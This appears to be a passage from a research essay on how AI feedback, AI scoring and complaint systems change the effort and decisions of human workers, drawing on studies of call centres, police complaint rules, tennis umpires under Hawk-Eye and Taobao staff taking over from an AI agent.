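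Every employee made 100 calls a day for a month and received a daily email that highlighted mistakes and suggested better wording. An AI wrote the feedback for about half of them, and experienced managers wrote it for the rest. The company separately and randomly decided whether an email would name an AI or a manager as its source. About half of the employees therefore received false information about who had assessed them. The table shows the average amount an employee in each group collected per day, in local currency.

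| Actual source of the feedback | Source named in the email | Collected per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |

Employees who got feedback from an AI collected 12.9% more than those who got it from managers. Those who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. Among employees who knew the true source of their feedback, those with AI feedback collected about 6.9% more, so disclosing the source removed roughly half of the benefit.

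The AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee per day, but the AI identified about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. Employees who received AI feedback stopped making about 18 of the mistakes flagged in the first week when the email named a manager as the source, but only 14 when it named the AI. The feedback was equally good either way, so the AI label seems to have made people learn less from it.

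In a survey after the experiment, employees who believed that an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues treat these as likely reasons for the disclosure effect, but the evidence is only suggestive. Everyone made the same number of calls, so any change in effort had to occur within calls. The experiment didn't measure that effort, only money collected and mistakes corrected. Employees who ignored good advice because they doubted it may have been trying as hard as before.

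The disclosure effect was clear among people in their first three months at the company, but not among those who had been there longer. In the European call centre, however, new staff gained most from AI-based coaching. New people may therefore have the most to learn from AI feedback and also be the least willing to trust it. But nobody in the Asian experiment had been at the company for more than seven months, so its results are weak evidence about a dispatcher with ten years' experience.

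The size of the effect may also have changed since 2021, as people have become used to AI. A more recent study suggests that the label still matters, at least to what people say they would do. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a fictional supervisor. Everyone read the same text, but it was described as written by the supervisor alone, written by the supervisor and refined with AI, written by AI and approved by the supervisor, or written by AI and passed on unchanged.

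Participants rated how strongly they would intend to correct the mistake on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.02 for the supervisor's own text, 5.56 for the mixed version the supervisor wrote first, 5.18 for the one the AI wrote first, and 4.43 for the unchanged AI text. The gap was wider when participants rated how likely they would be to take professional questions to the supervisor, with averages of 5.31 for the supervisor's own text and 3.43 for the AI's. This second rating may be especially relevant to people who back up an AI, because a responder who is unsure about a chatbot's label may need to ask someone.

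Participants said how they would react to an imaginary situation, and Marót and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may overstate what would happen at work. The supervisor in the scenario also forwards an AI's text without changing a word, so participants may have objected mainly to the lack of attention to the employee rather than to the use of AI. General anxiety about AI explained little of the pattern, which fits that interpretation.

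Hiding the source of the feedback would be a poor solution even if it preserved the full 13%. Responders will usually find out that software transcribes and rates their calls, and a manager who has lied about it will then have a bigger problem than the disclosure effect. It is more useful to look for ways to present AI feedback openly without losing its benefits. Agents at the European call centre welcomed the AI's charts of their progress when trainers presented the charts, according to interviews that accompanied the study.

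### When the score affects pay

The evidence about AI scores with more at stake is mainly accounts from workers and their representatives. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the agents surveyed worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis.

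Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and software suppliers usually assured them that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives doubted this and feared that it also assessed tone, penalised certain accents or disadvantaged neurodiverse employees. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scores worked. People who receive an unexplained score are still being judged, but they learn little from it because they can't tell what to change.

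The representatives say that 40% of variable pay can depend on sentiment scores, but variable pay is only part of a person's wages. Suppose a responder at the helpline earns $120 a day and a tenth of that is variable. The score would then put at most $4.80 a day at risk, or $0.16 for each of 30 cases. This is much less than the $0.50 per check in the earlier example, though it could still discourage a check that was only just worthwhile. The effect on a person's standing or job security might well be larger, but it is harder to quantify.

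Hostility was lower in workplaces where employees could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This may be because the right to challenge a score makes people feel fairly treated, or because employers who allow challenges are better in other ways, such as consulting staff before they buy the software. In many of the workplaces that Pannini and Benassi studied, employers consulted staff only after the decision.

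Their research measured attitudes and didn't track whether anyone worked less. Union representatives are also more likely to hear from workers with a grievance than from contented ones. The complaints still matter because the telemarketing experiment linked a sense of unfair treatment to shirking. But a dissatisfied employee doesn't necessarily stop trying, and some people respond to a bad measure by working around it.

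Crisis counsellors in Missouri described doing this after the United States launched 988, its national suicide and crisis line, in 2022. The launch brought new performance measures, including recommended limits on call length. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis interviewed 21 counsellors and seven managers about the change. Counsellors sometimes stretched the limits or adapted the standard safety plan when a caller needed something different, according to WashU Brown School's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment*.

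If their accounts are accurate, these counsellors put in more time than the measures called for. Transparent management also helped to keep up their morale. The research relied on self-reports, and counsellors have an obvious reason to say they put callers first. The university's account does not mention AI scoring. A human manager who learns that a call ran long because someone was suicidal can excuse it, but an automatic scoring system might mark it down. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that professionals will do only what a score rewards.

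### What reconciles the results

Some of the disagreement comes from treating output as if it were effort. In the debt-collection experiment, AI feedback raised collections by about 7% when employees knew it came from an AI. They could have become 7% more skilled and tried just as hard as before, or become 15% more skilled and put in 7% less effort, since 1.15 × 0.93 is about 1.07. Feedback can therefore improve performance and reduce effort at the same time.

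It matters a great deal for a human backstop which of these happened, because better wording doesn't help a responder find a danger in a transcript they never opened. It may not matter to a helpline that wants more polite calls or quicker bookings.

Whether feedback informs workers or judges them explains more of the pattern. In the debt-collection experiment, the managers who gave feedback had no say in promotions or dismissals. At the gas company, the figures had almost no effect on pay. In the European call centre, agents received the AI's data from a trainer whose job was to help them improve. The strongest complaints came from UK call centres, where workers couldn't see the criteria for scores that could affect their pay.

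But this explanation is uncertain. The evidence about coaching comes mostly from experiments that measured results, while the evidence about pay comes from surveys and interviews that recorded opinions. Surveying the debt collectors about morale, or measuring the UK workers' output, might have shown a much smaller contrast. The debt collectors were also still on probation, so they presumably knew that their results mattered even though the feedback itself didn't decide their future. None of these studies gave everyone the same AI feedback and varied only whether it counted towards pay or an appraisal.

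People's existing motivation explains some of the remaining differences. Monitoring changed behaviour most among telemarketers who thought poorly of their employer, and access to the data changed it most among mechanics with little interest in the work itself. Scoring may therefore raise effort more among responders who are putting in little effort than among those who already check conscientiously.

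It remains unclear whether putting a human between the AI and the employee helps. Trainers made good use of AI data in the European call centre. In the Hungarian study, however, a supervisor's approval of the AI's text didn't raise people's willingness to correct the mistake by a statistically significant amount compared with the AI's text alone. At the gas company, direct access to the data helped most where supervisors gave little support. A good coach may make AI feedback more useful, but employees with a poor coach may do better with a dashboard.

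The results for experienced staff also conflict. Longer-serving agents gained from AI-based coaching in Europe, but the best sales workers lost productivity under an AI supervisor. Long-serving workers aren't necessarily the best performers, and the two systems worked differently, but nobody has tested whether either difference explains the results.

An experiment at a helpline could settle the main question more directly. Every responder would receive the same scoring and coaching, but the scores would count towards appraisals for only a randomly selected half. Researchers would record how often each group opened transcripts before acting on the chatbot's label, and how many seeded test cases they caught. If the two groups had similar scores but the group whose scores counted opened fewer transcripts, being judged would be reducing effort in a way that none of the existing studies could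 have detected.

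## How complaints change which mistakes responders make

An AI scorer can rate every conversation, but complaint software only processes cases that someone complained about. The people a helpline fails most badly may never complain.

In the earlier example, a tenant's family has headaches that clear up outdoors. A responder who suspects carbon monoxide tells the family to switch off the boiler, leave the house and wait for an emergency engineer. If the engineer finds nothing, the tenant has spent a cold evening outside for no reason and may well complain. If the responder instead books a repair for next week, the tenant gets what they asked for. If the family then falls ill, people may not connect the illness with the conversation.

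Complaints expose false alarms more reliably than missed dangers, because people know when a false alarm has inconvenienced them, but a caller whose danger was missed is often satisfied. Some misses do come to light, and a death could lead to an inquiry and far more trouble for responders than complaints about false alarms. But most missed dangers don't end in a death, and responders may not learn of them for months, if ever.

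People who didn't get help give up on complaining more easily than people who feel mistreated, even when they know that nobody helped them. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Ba (2020) studied complaints against the Chicago police. People could start a complaint by phone or online, but they had to sign a sworn statement in person at a single office, which moved to another part of the city in December 2011. The move changed how far people had to travel for reasons unrelated to their complaints. One standard deviation of extra travel made people 6.2% less likely to complete a complaint about a violation of their rights, such as excessive force, and 16.3% less likely to complete one about a failure to provide a service. Ba estimates that dropping the signature requirement would increase investigations by about 5% for rights violations and 38% for failures of service.

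Small obstacles therefore stop complaints about missing help before they stop other complaints. A helpline's complaint form may have the same effect if it asks for a case number and a description of what went wrong.

### When to send help

Complaints can change a responder's decisions without changing their effort. Suppose a responder reads the whole transcript and puts the probability of danger at p. Let F be what a false alarm costs and M what a miss costs. Sending help costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not sending it costs p × M, so the responder should send help when

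p > F/(F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Suppose complaints about false alarms lead to awkward meetings or a worse appraisal for the responder, which adds 2 to F. The threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, and the responder stops sending help to people whose chance of being in danger is between 10% and 25%.

In 100 cases that each have a 15% chance of danger, sending help every time produces 85 false alarms and 85 units of harm to the public. Never sending help produces 15 misses and 135 units of harm. By pushing responders from the first policy to the second, complaints have made the public worse off by 50 units, even though the helpline now receives fewer complaints and seems to have improved.

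Complaints can also make responders too cautious. If missed dangers regularly led to complaints that added 9 to M, the threshold would fall to 1/19, or about 5%. In 100 cases, each with a 7% chance of danger, the responder would then send help every time, for a total loss of 93, when doing nothing would have led to a loss of 63. Emergency engineers would visit more houses with nothing wrong, so people in real danger would wait longer.

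In these examples the responder still reads every word, judges for themselves and recognises the danger as well as ever. A manager who looks only at missed dangers could easily mistake a higher threshold for disengagement. Counting false alarms too helps to tell them apart, because a higher threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms, while a responder who pays less attention is likely to make more of at least one kind of mistake without making fewer of the other. Seeded test cases can show the difference if some contain a hidden danger and others only look dangerous.

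### Why a manager might ignore valid complaints

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an organisation that relies on complaints to supervise its staff. An official decides whether to give an applicant a benefit, such as a medical procedure or permission to immigrate, and judges correctly with probability q. The applicant knows whether they qualify but wants the benefit either way, so they complain if wrongly refused but not if wrongly approved. The official incurs a penalty if the manager investigates and finds a mistake.

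Suppose the official believes that an applicant doesn't qualify. Refusing is risky only if that belief is wrong and the manager investigates the complaint. Approving the request anyway is risky only if the belief is right and the manager happens to check a case that nobody complained about. The official will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) × (chance that the manager investigates a complaint) ≤ q × (chance that the manager checks a case without one).

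If the official is right 90% of the time, and the manager investigates every complaint and checks 10% of the other approvals, an honest refusal carries a 10% risk of a penalty (0.1 × 1). Giving in carries a 9% risk (0.9 × 0.1). The official is therefore slightly safer approving a request they are 90% sure they should refuse.

Prendergast's remedy is for the manager to ignore some valid complaints and check more of the cases that nobody complained about. How far to go depends on the official's accuracy. Under one of the paper's cost assumptions, if the official is right 90% of the time, the manager should investigate 99% of complaints and check 11% of the approvals that drew no complaint, which is barely a change. If the official is right 70% of the time, the manager should investigate 89% of complaints instead of 100%, and check 38% of those approvals instead of 30%. A less accurate official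 needs more protection from complaints because they have more reason to fear that a refusal is mistaken.

The drawback of this policy is that the manager knowingly leaves some mistakes uncorrected. Prendergast also shows that organisations may delay decisions until officials feel more certain, and that their oversight ends up biased against applicants. In this theory, organisations accept slowness and indifference to complaints, both familiar faults of bureaucracies, in order to get officials to say no when they should.

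A helpline responder faces a similar temptation with a caller who demands something they shouldn't have. The boiler case differs because the tenant doesn't know about the danger and would want to be told. Prendergast (2002) argues in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that when consumers want the same thing as the organisation, their feedback improves decisions, and so does giving them more information. For example, the helpline could send tenants a list of carbon monoxide symptoms after every boiler call, so that some notice a missed danger and report it while there is still time to act.

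AI could make responders more or less tempted to give in. Software that processes every complaint makes each one more likely to get the responder in trouble, which gives responders more reason to avoid complaints. An AI scorer that examines every conversation could reduce the temptation by making it more likely that someone finds a mistake when nobody complained, but only if the scorer can detect a missed danger. If it checks only for a greeting and a confirmed address, the boiler case passes and giving in remains safer for the responder.

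### Los Angeles police after the Rampart scandal

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) changed how it handled complaints twice in five years, first making them more threatening to officers and then less. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) uses these changes to study how officers respond when complaints become more threatening. The title is the officers' term for driving past in a patrol car without getting involved.

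In 1997, the public learned of serious crimes by members of an anti-gang squad in the city's Rampart district. From 1998, the department sent every complaint against an officer to its internal affairs division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department wouldn't promote or transfer an officer with an open complaint, and investigations averaged almost nine months in 1999. The department removed about 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and dismissed 60 in 1998.

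The backlog became unmanageable, so in November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Upheld complaints fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005.

Arrests per recorded crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and returned to their 1998 level by 2006. For more serious crimes, such as homicide, robbery and burglary, the rate fell by 29% and then regained about half of that drop. Drug arrests, which often depend on an officer choosing to step in, fell by about 45% and recovered fully.

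Prendergast compared the LAPD with the county sheriff's department, which polices nearby communities and had no such change in its complaint rules. The sheriff's arrest rate varied by no more than 4% after 1998. It was also fairly steady at nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory. Arrests inside the city by other agencies, including the FBI and the state highway patrol, showed no similar fall and recovery.

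In a 2003 survey, more than 90% of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being proactive on the street. Officers took much less risk by doing too little. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 complaints the department upheld for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most serious crimes never lead to an arrest, so a victim can seldom tell whether an officer made a real effort, whereas suspects know when an officer has stopped them and can complain about it.

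The 40% figure probably isn't the best estimate of the effect. When Prendergast compared individual LAPD and sheriff's stations across several serious crimes, the average fall between 1999 and 2002 was about 26%, or 12% when each crime counted equally. These averages are smaller partly because they include 1999, before most of the fall took place.

Prendergast cites the timing of the fall in arrests as evidence against the explanation that the scandal itself caused it by making people stop cooperating with the police. Arrests fell mainly from 2000, well after the scandal broke, and recovered after a 2002 rule change that the department didn't publicise. The acquittal of officers who had beaten Rodney King caused a much greater public outcry in 1992, but arrests relative to serious crime fell by only 18% around that time, compared with 39% after 1998.

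A 2001 agreement with the federal government probably didn't cause the recovery, because it placed new restrictions on officers but their activity rose. Prendergast also thinks it unlikely that the public began to make more serious complaints after 1998, since people have more reason to bring minor complaints when the department investigates every complaint.

These replies are strong evidence that the complaint rules affected what officers did, but they don't show how much of the effect came from complaints being one-sided. The 1998 policy also brought long delays and many more dismissals. An equally harsh system that treated suspects' and victims' complaints equally might still have frightened officers into doing less.

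Some of the lost arrests may have been unjustified, so fewer arrests don't necessarily mean less protection for the public. After the department relaxed the rules, officers' use of force rose by more than a third relative to serious crime. But homicides in LAPD territory also rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while they didn't change in the sheriff's areas. That is worrying, though the two areas were already on different trends before 1998. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

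### Why Chicago was different

Research on Chicago police shows that complaints can improve behaviour without reducing effort. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera (2019) studied police union memos that alerted officers to the consequences of complaints. Serious complaints fell significantly after the memos, with no effect on crime or officers' effort.

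Ba and Rivera argue that studies of scandals mix up closer oversight and public outrage. In a later version of the research, in Rivera (2023), *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime*, they examined two unexpected court rulings that increased oversight with little public notice. Reported misconduct fell, while crime and police activity stayed the same. But after a major scandal, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose without an equivalent rise in arrests.

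Average effects can hide differences between police officers. In *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024) studied a 2014 ruling that opened complaint records to the public and a letter about the ruling from the union's president. Complaints fell by between 37% and 60%. Officers with few or no complaints made fewer arrests that led to no conviction, which suggests that they chose whom to arrest more carefully. There is only suggestive evidence that officers with the most complaints started to withdraw after the letter.

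Other research also suggests that oversight doesn't always make police do less. Rozema and Schanzenbach (in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*) found that Chicago officers behaved better after the city upheld a complaint against them, with no sign of disengagement. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations reduced neither officers' effort nor their use of force. Seattle officers did make fewer stops after a federal investigation began in 2011, but Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found no detectable effect on public safety, which suggests that the stops they gave up did little to prevent crime.

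Different complaint rules may explain much of the contrast between the cities. In Los Angeles, any complaint, true or false, could block an officer's promotion for months. In Chicago, Ba reports, an officer didn't have to answer a complaint until the complainant signed the sworn statement, and an unsigned complaint left no mark on the officer's disciplinary history. A Chicago officer could therefore reduce the risk from complaints by behaving better. In Los Angeles, where officers believed that gang members made false complaints to hold back effective police, the surest way to reduce the risk was to deal with fewer people.

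Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the cities differ in many other ways. If it is right, a helpline should worry most about systems that count complaints before anyone investigates them, as the Metropolitan Police's risk score does. If a complaint counts against responders even when they handled the case well, they have a reason to avoid the kinds of case that produce complaints, and an opaque AI score could create the same problem.

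Complaints also do some good, which a helpline would lose if it ignored them altogether. Ba found that in Chicago's non-white neighbourhoods, police used force more often where the complaint office was farther away. Responders who know callers can complain may likewise be less tempted to be rude or end a difficult call early.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Police complaints go to human investigators, but professional tennis players can challenge an umpire's decision and have a machine settle it. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when men's tournaments introduced these challenges in 2006. The figures here come from the paper's 2025 version.

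The machine is Hawk-Eye, a set of cameras and software that works out where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Tournaments had used it for television before they allowed challenges, so the researchers could identify umpires' mistakes in both periods. Their data covered 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them, and included 16,812 balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line.

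On these close calls, the mistake rate fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points from about 14%. That estimate adjusts for differences in the shots and matches, and it isn't statistically significant. The change in which mistakes umpires made was clearer. Mistakes rose by 34%, or 8.5 percentage points, on balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, and fell on balls that landed just in. Among all balls within 20 millimetres of a line on either side, the share umpires called in rose from 42.8% before challenges were introduced to 49% afterwards.

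Almog and colleagues attribute this to how hard each kind of mistake is to correct. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges, the player wins the point. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the players can't resume the rally where it left off. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of an angry player and a stadium crowd that has just seen the mistake on a big screen. Umpires could avoid this situation by calling a ball in when they are unsure.

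To estimate how much umpires disliked each mistake, the researchers built a model in which attention takes effort and umpires choose how attentive to be. They gave a correct call a value of 1 and a mistake that nobody challenged a value of 0. They used matches without challenges to estimate how much effort attention takes, then worked out what value an overturned call must have had to explain umpires' decisions in matches with challenges. A wrong "in" call that Hawk-Eye overturned was worth about 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An overturned "out" call was worth −0.37, so umpires disliked it more than a mistake that nobody corrected. The researchers describe this as umpires caring 37% more about wrongly stopping play once calls could be challenged.

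If both mistakes matter equally, an umpire should call a ball out when they are more than 50% sure that it was. If wrongly stopping play counts 37% more than wrongly letting it continue, the threshold rises to 1.37/2.37, or about 58%. This calculation leaves out any change in attention, but even a modest change in the weights can affect many of the closest calls.

Umpires also seem to have paid more attention during rallies, when their concentration can lapse. Their mistake rate on close calls in rallies fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 17%. On serves, they were probably concentrating hard already, because they know when the ball is coming and roughly where it will land. Their mistake rate on close serves didn't fall overall, and on serves within 20 millimetres of the line it rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 22.9%. Oversight apparently helped where umpires could still pay more attention,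 but elsewhere it mostly changed which mistakes they made, and it increased the total on the hardest calls.

The change took more than a year to appear in full. It was also clearer in the early rounds, where umpires tend to be less skilled, than from the quarter-finals onwards. A helpline that tests a new complaint system for three months on its best staff might therefore miss a similar change.

Challenges resemble complaints because someone with an interest in the result starts the review. But Hawk-Eye also corrects the mistake within seconds. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions are "way better" with the machine, even though umpires make more mistakes on some balls. No machine corrects the booking when a helpline responder chooses the wrong engineer, so the same change in behaviour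 could do more harm there.

The tournaments also didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during the period, so the effect occurred without any threat to their ratings. Responders have another reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes if complaints about them count towards their appraisals.

In tennis, either mistake hurts a player who is there to challenge it. Players challenged about 45% of the wrong "out" calls and 42% of the wrong "in" calls. Although complaints were almost balanced, umpires still changed their decisions because having one mistake exposed was more unpleasant than having the other exposed. At a helpline, the more dangerous mistake may never be exposed. This suggests that responders have a stronger incentive to make that mistake, although those who care about callers' safety would have a reason to resist it that tennis umpires mostly lack.

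### Complaint rates when AI takes the easy cases

A front-line AI can raise a responder's complaint rate even if the responder handles every case as before. Suppose callers complain about 2% of routine cases and 10% of hard ones, and a responder used to handle 80 routine cases and 20 hard ones. If the AI now settles 60 of the routine cases, the responder is left with 20 of each kind, and the expected complaint rate rises from 3.6% to 6%.

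| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Expected complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 80 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| After the chatbot | 20 | 20 | 2.4 | 6% |

The complaint rate rises by two-thirds, although the responder receives fewer complaints. If the helpline then fills the spare time with more cases of the same mix, the responder will receive 6 complaints per 100 cases instead of 3.6. The real increase could be larger, because many callers are already frustrated when they get past the chatbot. If this raised the complaint rate on hard cases from 10% to 12%, the overall rate would be 7%.

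A manager who sees only the rate may conclude that the responder has become careless. The responder may then try to lower the rate in the way complaints encourage, by giving callers what they ask for and sending fewer false alarms. In the threshold example, this would add further to F, even though nobody had become less satisfied with how the responder handled any particular kind of case.

In the Chicago data, officers with no complaints in the previous year made an arrest on 4.6% of their shifts, while those with three or more did so on 9.5%, according to Ba and colleagues. Complaint counts are therefore hard to interpret, because part of the difference in complaints may reflect how much officers did. But discarding the counts would lose a useful warning. When the researchers compared officers on the same kind of shift, arrests by those with the most complaints were 10.5% less likely to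 lead to charges than arrests by those with none.

The helpline can correct for the mix of routine and hard cases by comparing each responder's complaints with the number expected for their cases. With 20 routine and 20 hard cases, the expected number is 2.4, so a responder who averages 2.4 complaints per 40 cases is doing no worse than before. The comparison is still unreliable when the numbers are small. In a batch of 40 such cases, a typical responder would have no complaints about 8% of the time and would look outstanding by luck.

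The correction also requires someone to decide which cases were hard. If the helpline relies on the chatbot's labels, the tenant's boiler call counts as routine. The responder who spots the danger and sends the family outside then risks a complaint on a case where the expected number of complaints is close to zero.

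## How hard people try when they take over from a failed AI

Customer service workers at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, have to repair an AI's work, unlike the debt collectors, police officers and tennis umpires in the earlier studies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment there. It found signs that workers put less effort into a case if the customer was already angry with the AI when the worker took over. If that is right, human backup may be least effective for some of the customers who need it most.

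### The Taobao experiment

In May 2024, Alibaba developed an AI agent that could hold a whole conversation with a customer and carry out the solution. It dealt only with standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment. A worker supervised each of these chats on a separate screen and could take over at any time. Because workers couldn't watch everything, Alibaba also used two monitoring algorithms. One detected requests the AI couldn't handle, and the other detected frustration or suspicion in the customer's messages. An alert from either transferred the chat to the worker.

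The experiment covered 647 remote gig workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked without the AI agent. Then 302 randomly chosen workers began supervising it while still handling their other chats from start to finish. The remaining 345 continued to work without it.

Taobao pays its workers for each chat and normally multiplies the total by a coefficient that depends on the quality of their service. But for chats eligible for the AI, it paid by volume alone, whether the AI or a person did the work. A worker who took extra care over a chat that the AI had failed to handle spent more time for the same money. In the checking condition, B would have come only from the worker's own pride or sense of duty.

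The algorithms monitored the chats, not the workers, so the experiment shows how people behave when they back up an AI but not how being scored by an AI changes that behaviour. Alibaba has automated quality checks for its customer service, but the experiment didn't vary them, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether the checks affected these workers' pay.

### Which failures people could repair

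The researchers paired each of 11,069 chats that the AI had started with a similar one that a worker in the comparison group handled alone. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their pairs. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats.

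| How the takeover began | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

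The paper gives somewhat different figures for length, such as 40.8% instead of 50%, because it reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, and they were no more likely to contact the company again, though the chat took longer. After an emotional escalation (one that began when the algorithm detected frustration), ratings fell by almost a full point and there were about 57 extra repeat contacts across the 954 chats. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell by more than after a technical escalation but less than after an emotional one. Repeat contacts may have fallen, but that result was only marginally significant.

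The fall in ratings after emotional escalations is weak evidence that workers did a poor job, because ratings fell almost as much in chats where no human took over. Customers in those chats were no more likely than usual to come back, so Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions. Weighted by number of chats, the chats without a takeover account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth.

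The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence, because it appeared only after emotional escalations. But the pairing probably exaggerates the rise. These customers' first messages were no angrier than those in technical escalations, averaging 1.73 for negative emotion on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.84, so pairing by first message couldn't identify other customers who were about to get angry.

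A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a helpline's chatbot handles 1,000 contacts and its staff handle another 1,000 that begin in the same way. In each group, 100 people will get angry whoever answers and give a rating of 2, while everyone else gives 4. An algorithm picks the chatbot's 100 angry callers. Researchers match them with 100 staff contacts that have similar opening messages, but only about 10 of those callers got angry, so their average rating is 3.8. The chatbot's callers average 2, which is 1.8 points lower, even though the chatbot did no harm and everybody tried equally hard.

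### Signs of lower effort

Comparing the takeovers with each other avoids this problem because it doesn't use the paired chats. Wang and colleagues counted what workers did after taking over and used an AI model to rate what the workers wrote.

| After the takeover | Technical problem | Worker stepped in | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Worker's rounds of conversation | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
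| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Average reply time | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Information seeking (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Solutions offered (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 57% | 44% |

The largest gap is in the worker's share of the conversation, but this is weak evidence about effort because emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat. If a worker always contributes five rounds, their share is 63% when the AI has already had three rounds and 42% when it has had seven. Late takeovers could therefore explain nearly all of the gap even if workers tried just as hard.

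With frustrated customers, workers also replied about a second more slowly and took part in slightly fewer rounds than they did in technical escalations. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures, and neither difference is statistically significant.

Slow replies are a poor measure of effort. Chen, Yang and Fu (2026), in *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI*, studied a Chinese smart-home company where staff shared customer service with an AI. A one-unit increase in multitasking added 1.7 seconds to the response delay, so a one-second gap could simply mean a worker was busy.

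A slower reply can even be better for the customer. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment at a US meal-delivery company, where an AI suggested replies to 138 human agents. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that when an agent answered very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and that a longer delay improved their mood.

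The remaining differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Workers at Taobao sent frustrated customers about one fewer message, a drop of 11%. They also asked for less information, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 58%.

But the comparison doesn't adjust for the kind of problem. Payment issues made up 58% of emotional escalations and 41% of technical ones, and some problems may need fewer questions. The customer may also have already answered those questions for the AI.

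The content ratings could also be low for a worker who tried hard but whose customer left early, because the researchers told the AI model to give lower scores when a chat contained little evidence. Two trained assistants agreed closely with the model on a sample of chats, but they used the same criteria, which the researchers had developed from templates that Alibaba uses to evaluate its staff. The ratings therefore measured effort much as an AI scorer would, and missed some of the same things.

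Empathy was the only rating that hardly differed. The average was about 1.7, and workers could score 2 by pasting a scripted expression of sympathy, which takes a few seconds, whereas finding a solution can take several minutes. The similar ratings therefore don't show that workers cared equally about every customer.

### Did workers give up?

Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as learned helplessness, the passivity of people who believe that nothing they do will make a difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back such a customer.

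That is plausible, but nobody measured what the workers believed. They also had little chance to learn it from this AI. Before matching, 302 workers had 972 emotional escalations, or about three each in 17 days. But they could have learned it from earlier customers, since they had been in the job for about a year on average and an older chatbot had already been passing them the chats it failed to handle.

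A simpler explanation is that the workers had no other solution to offer. They followed the same standard procedures as the AI, so if a customer had already rejected the recommended solution, the worker might only have been able to repeat it.

The meal-delivery experiment in Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* contains an example of this. When customers complained repeatedly about the same issue, agents using the AI gave them more information but offered no more solutions than before. In some cases, the orders kept going wrong because of a new fulfilment centre. Agents could offer credit but couldn't fix the centre, and a customer pointed out that credit was "not a solution".

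The same experiment gives some evidence against the idea that people generally stop trying after a bot has failed. When the company's chatbot hadn't understood a customer, the agents who took over copied the AI's suggested replies slightly less often, by 1.8 percentage points. Someone who had given up would more likely have pasted whatever the AI suggested. The agents may have lost confidence in the AI, or thought the customer wanted no more automated replies. But the study counted only exact copies, so it treated a reply with one word changed as a rejection of the suggestion. Agents also copied more as the day went on, by about one percentage point for every 20 conversations, perhaps because they were getting tired.

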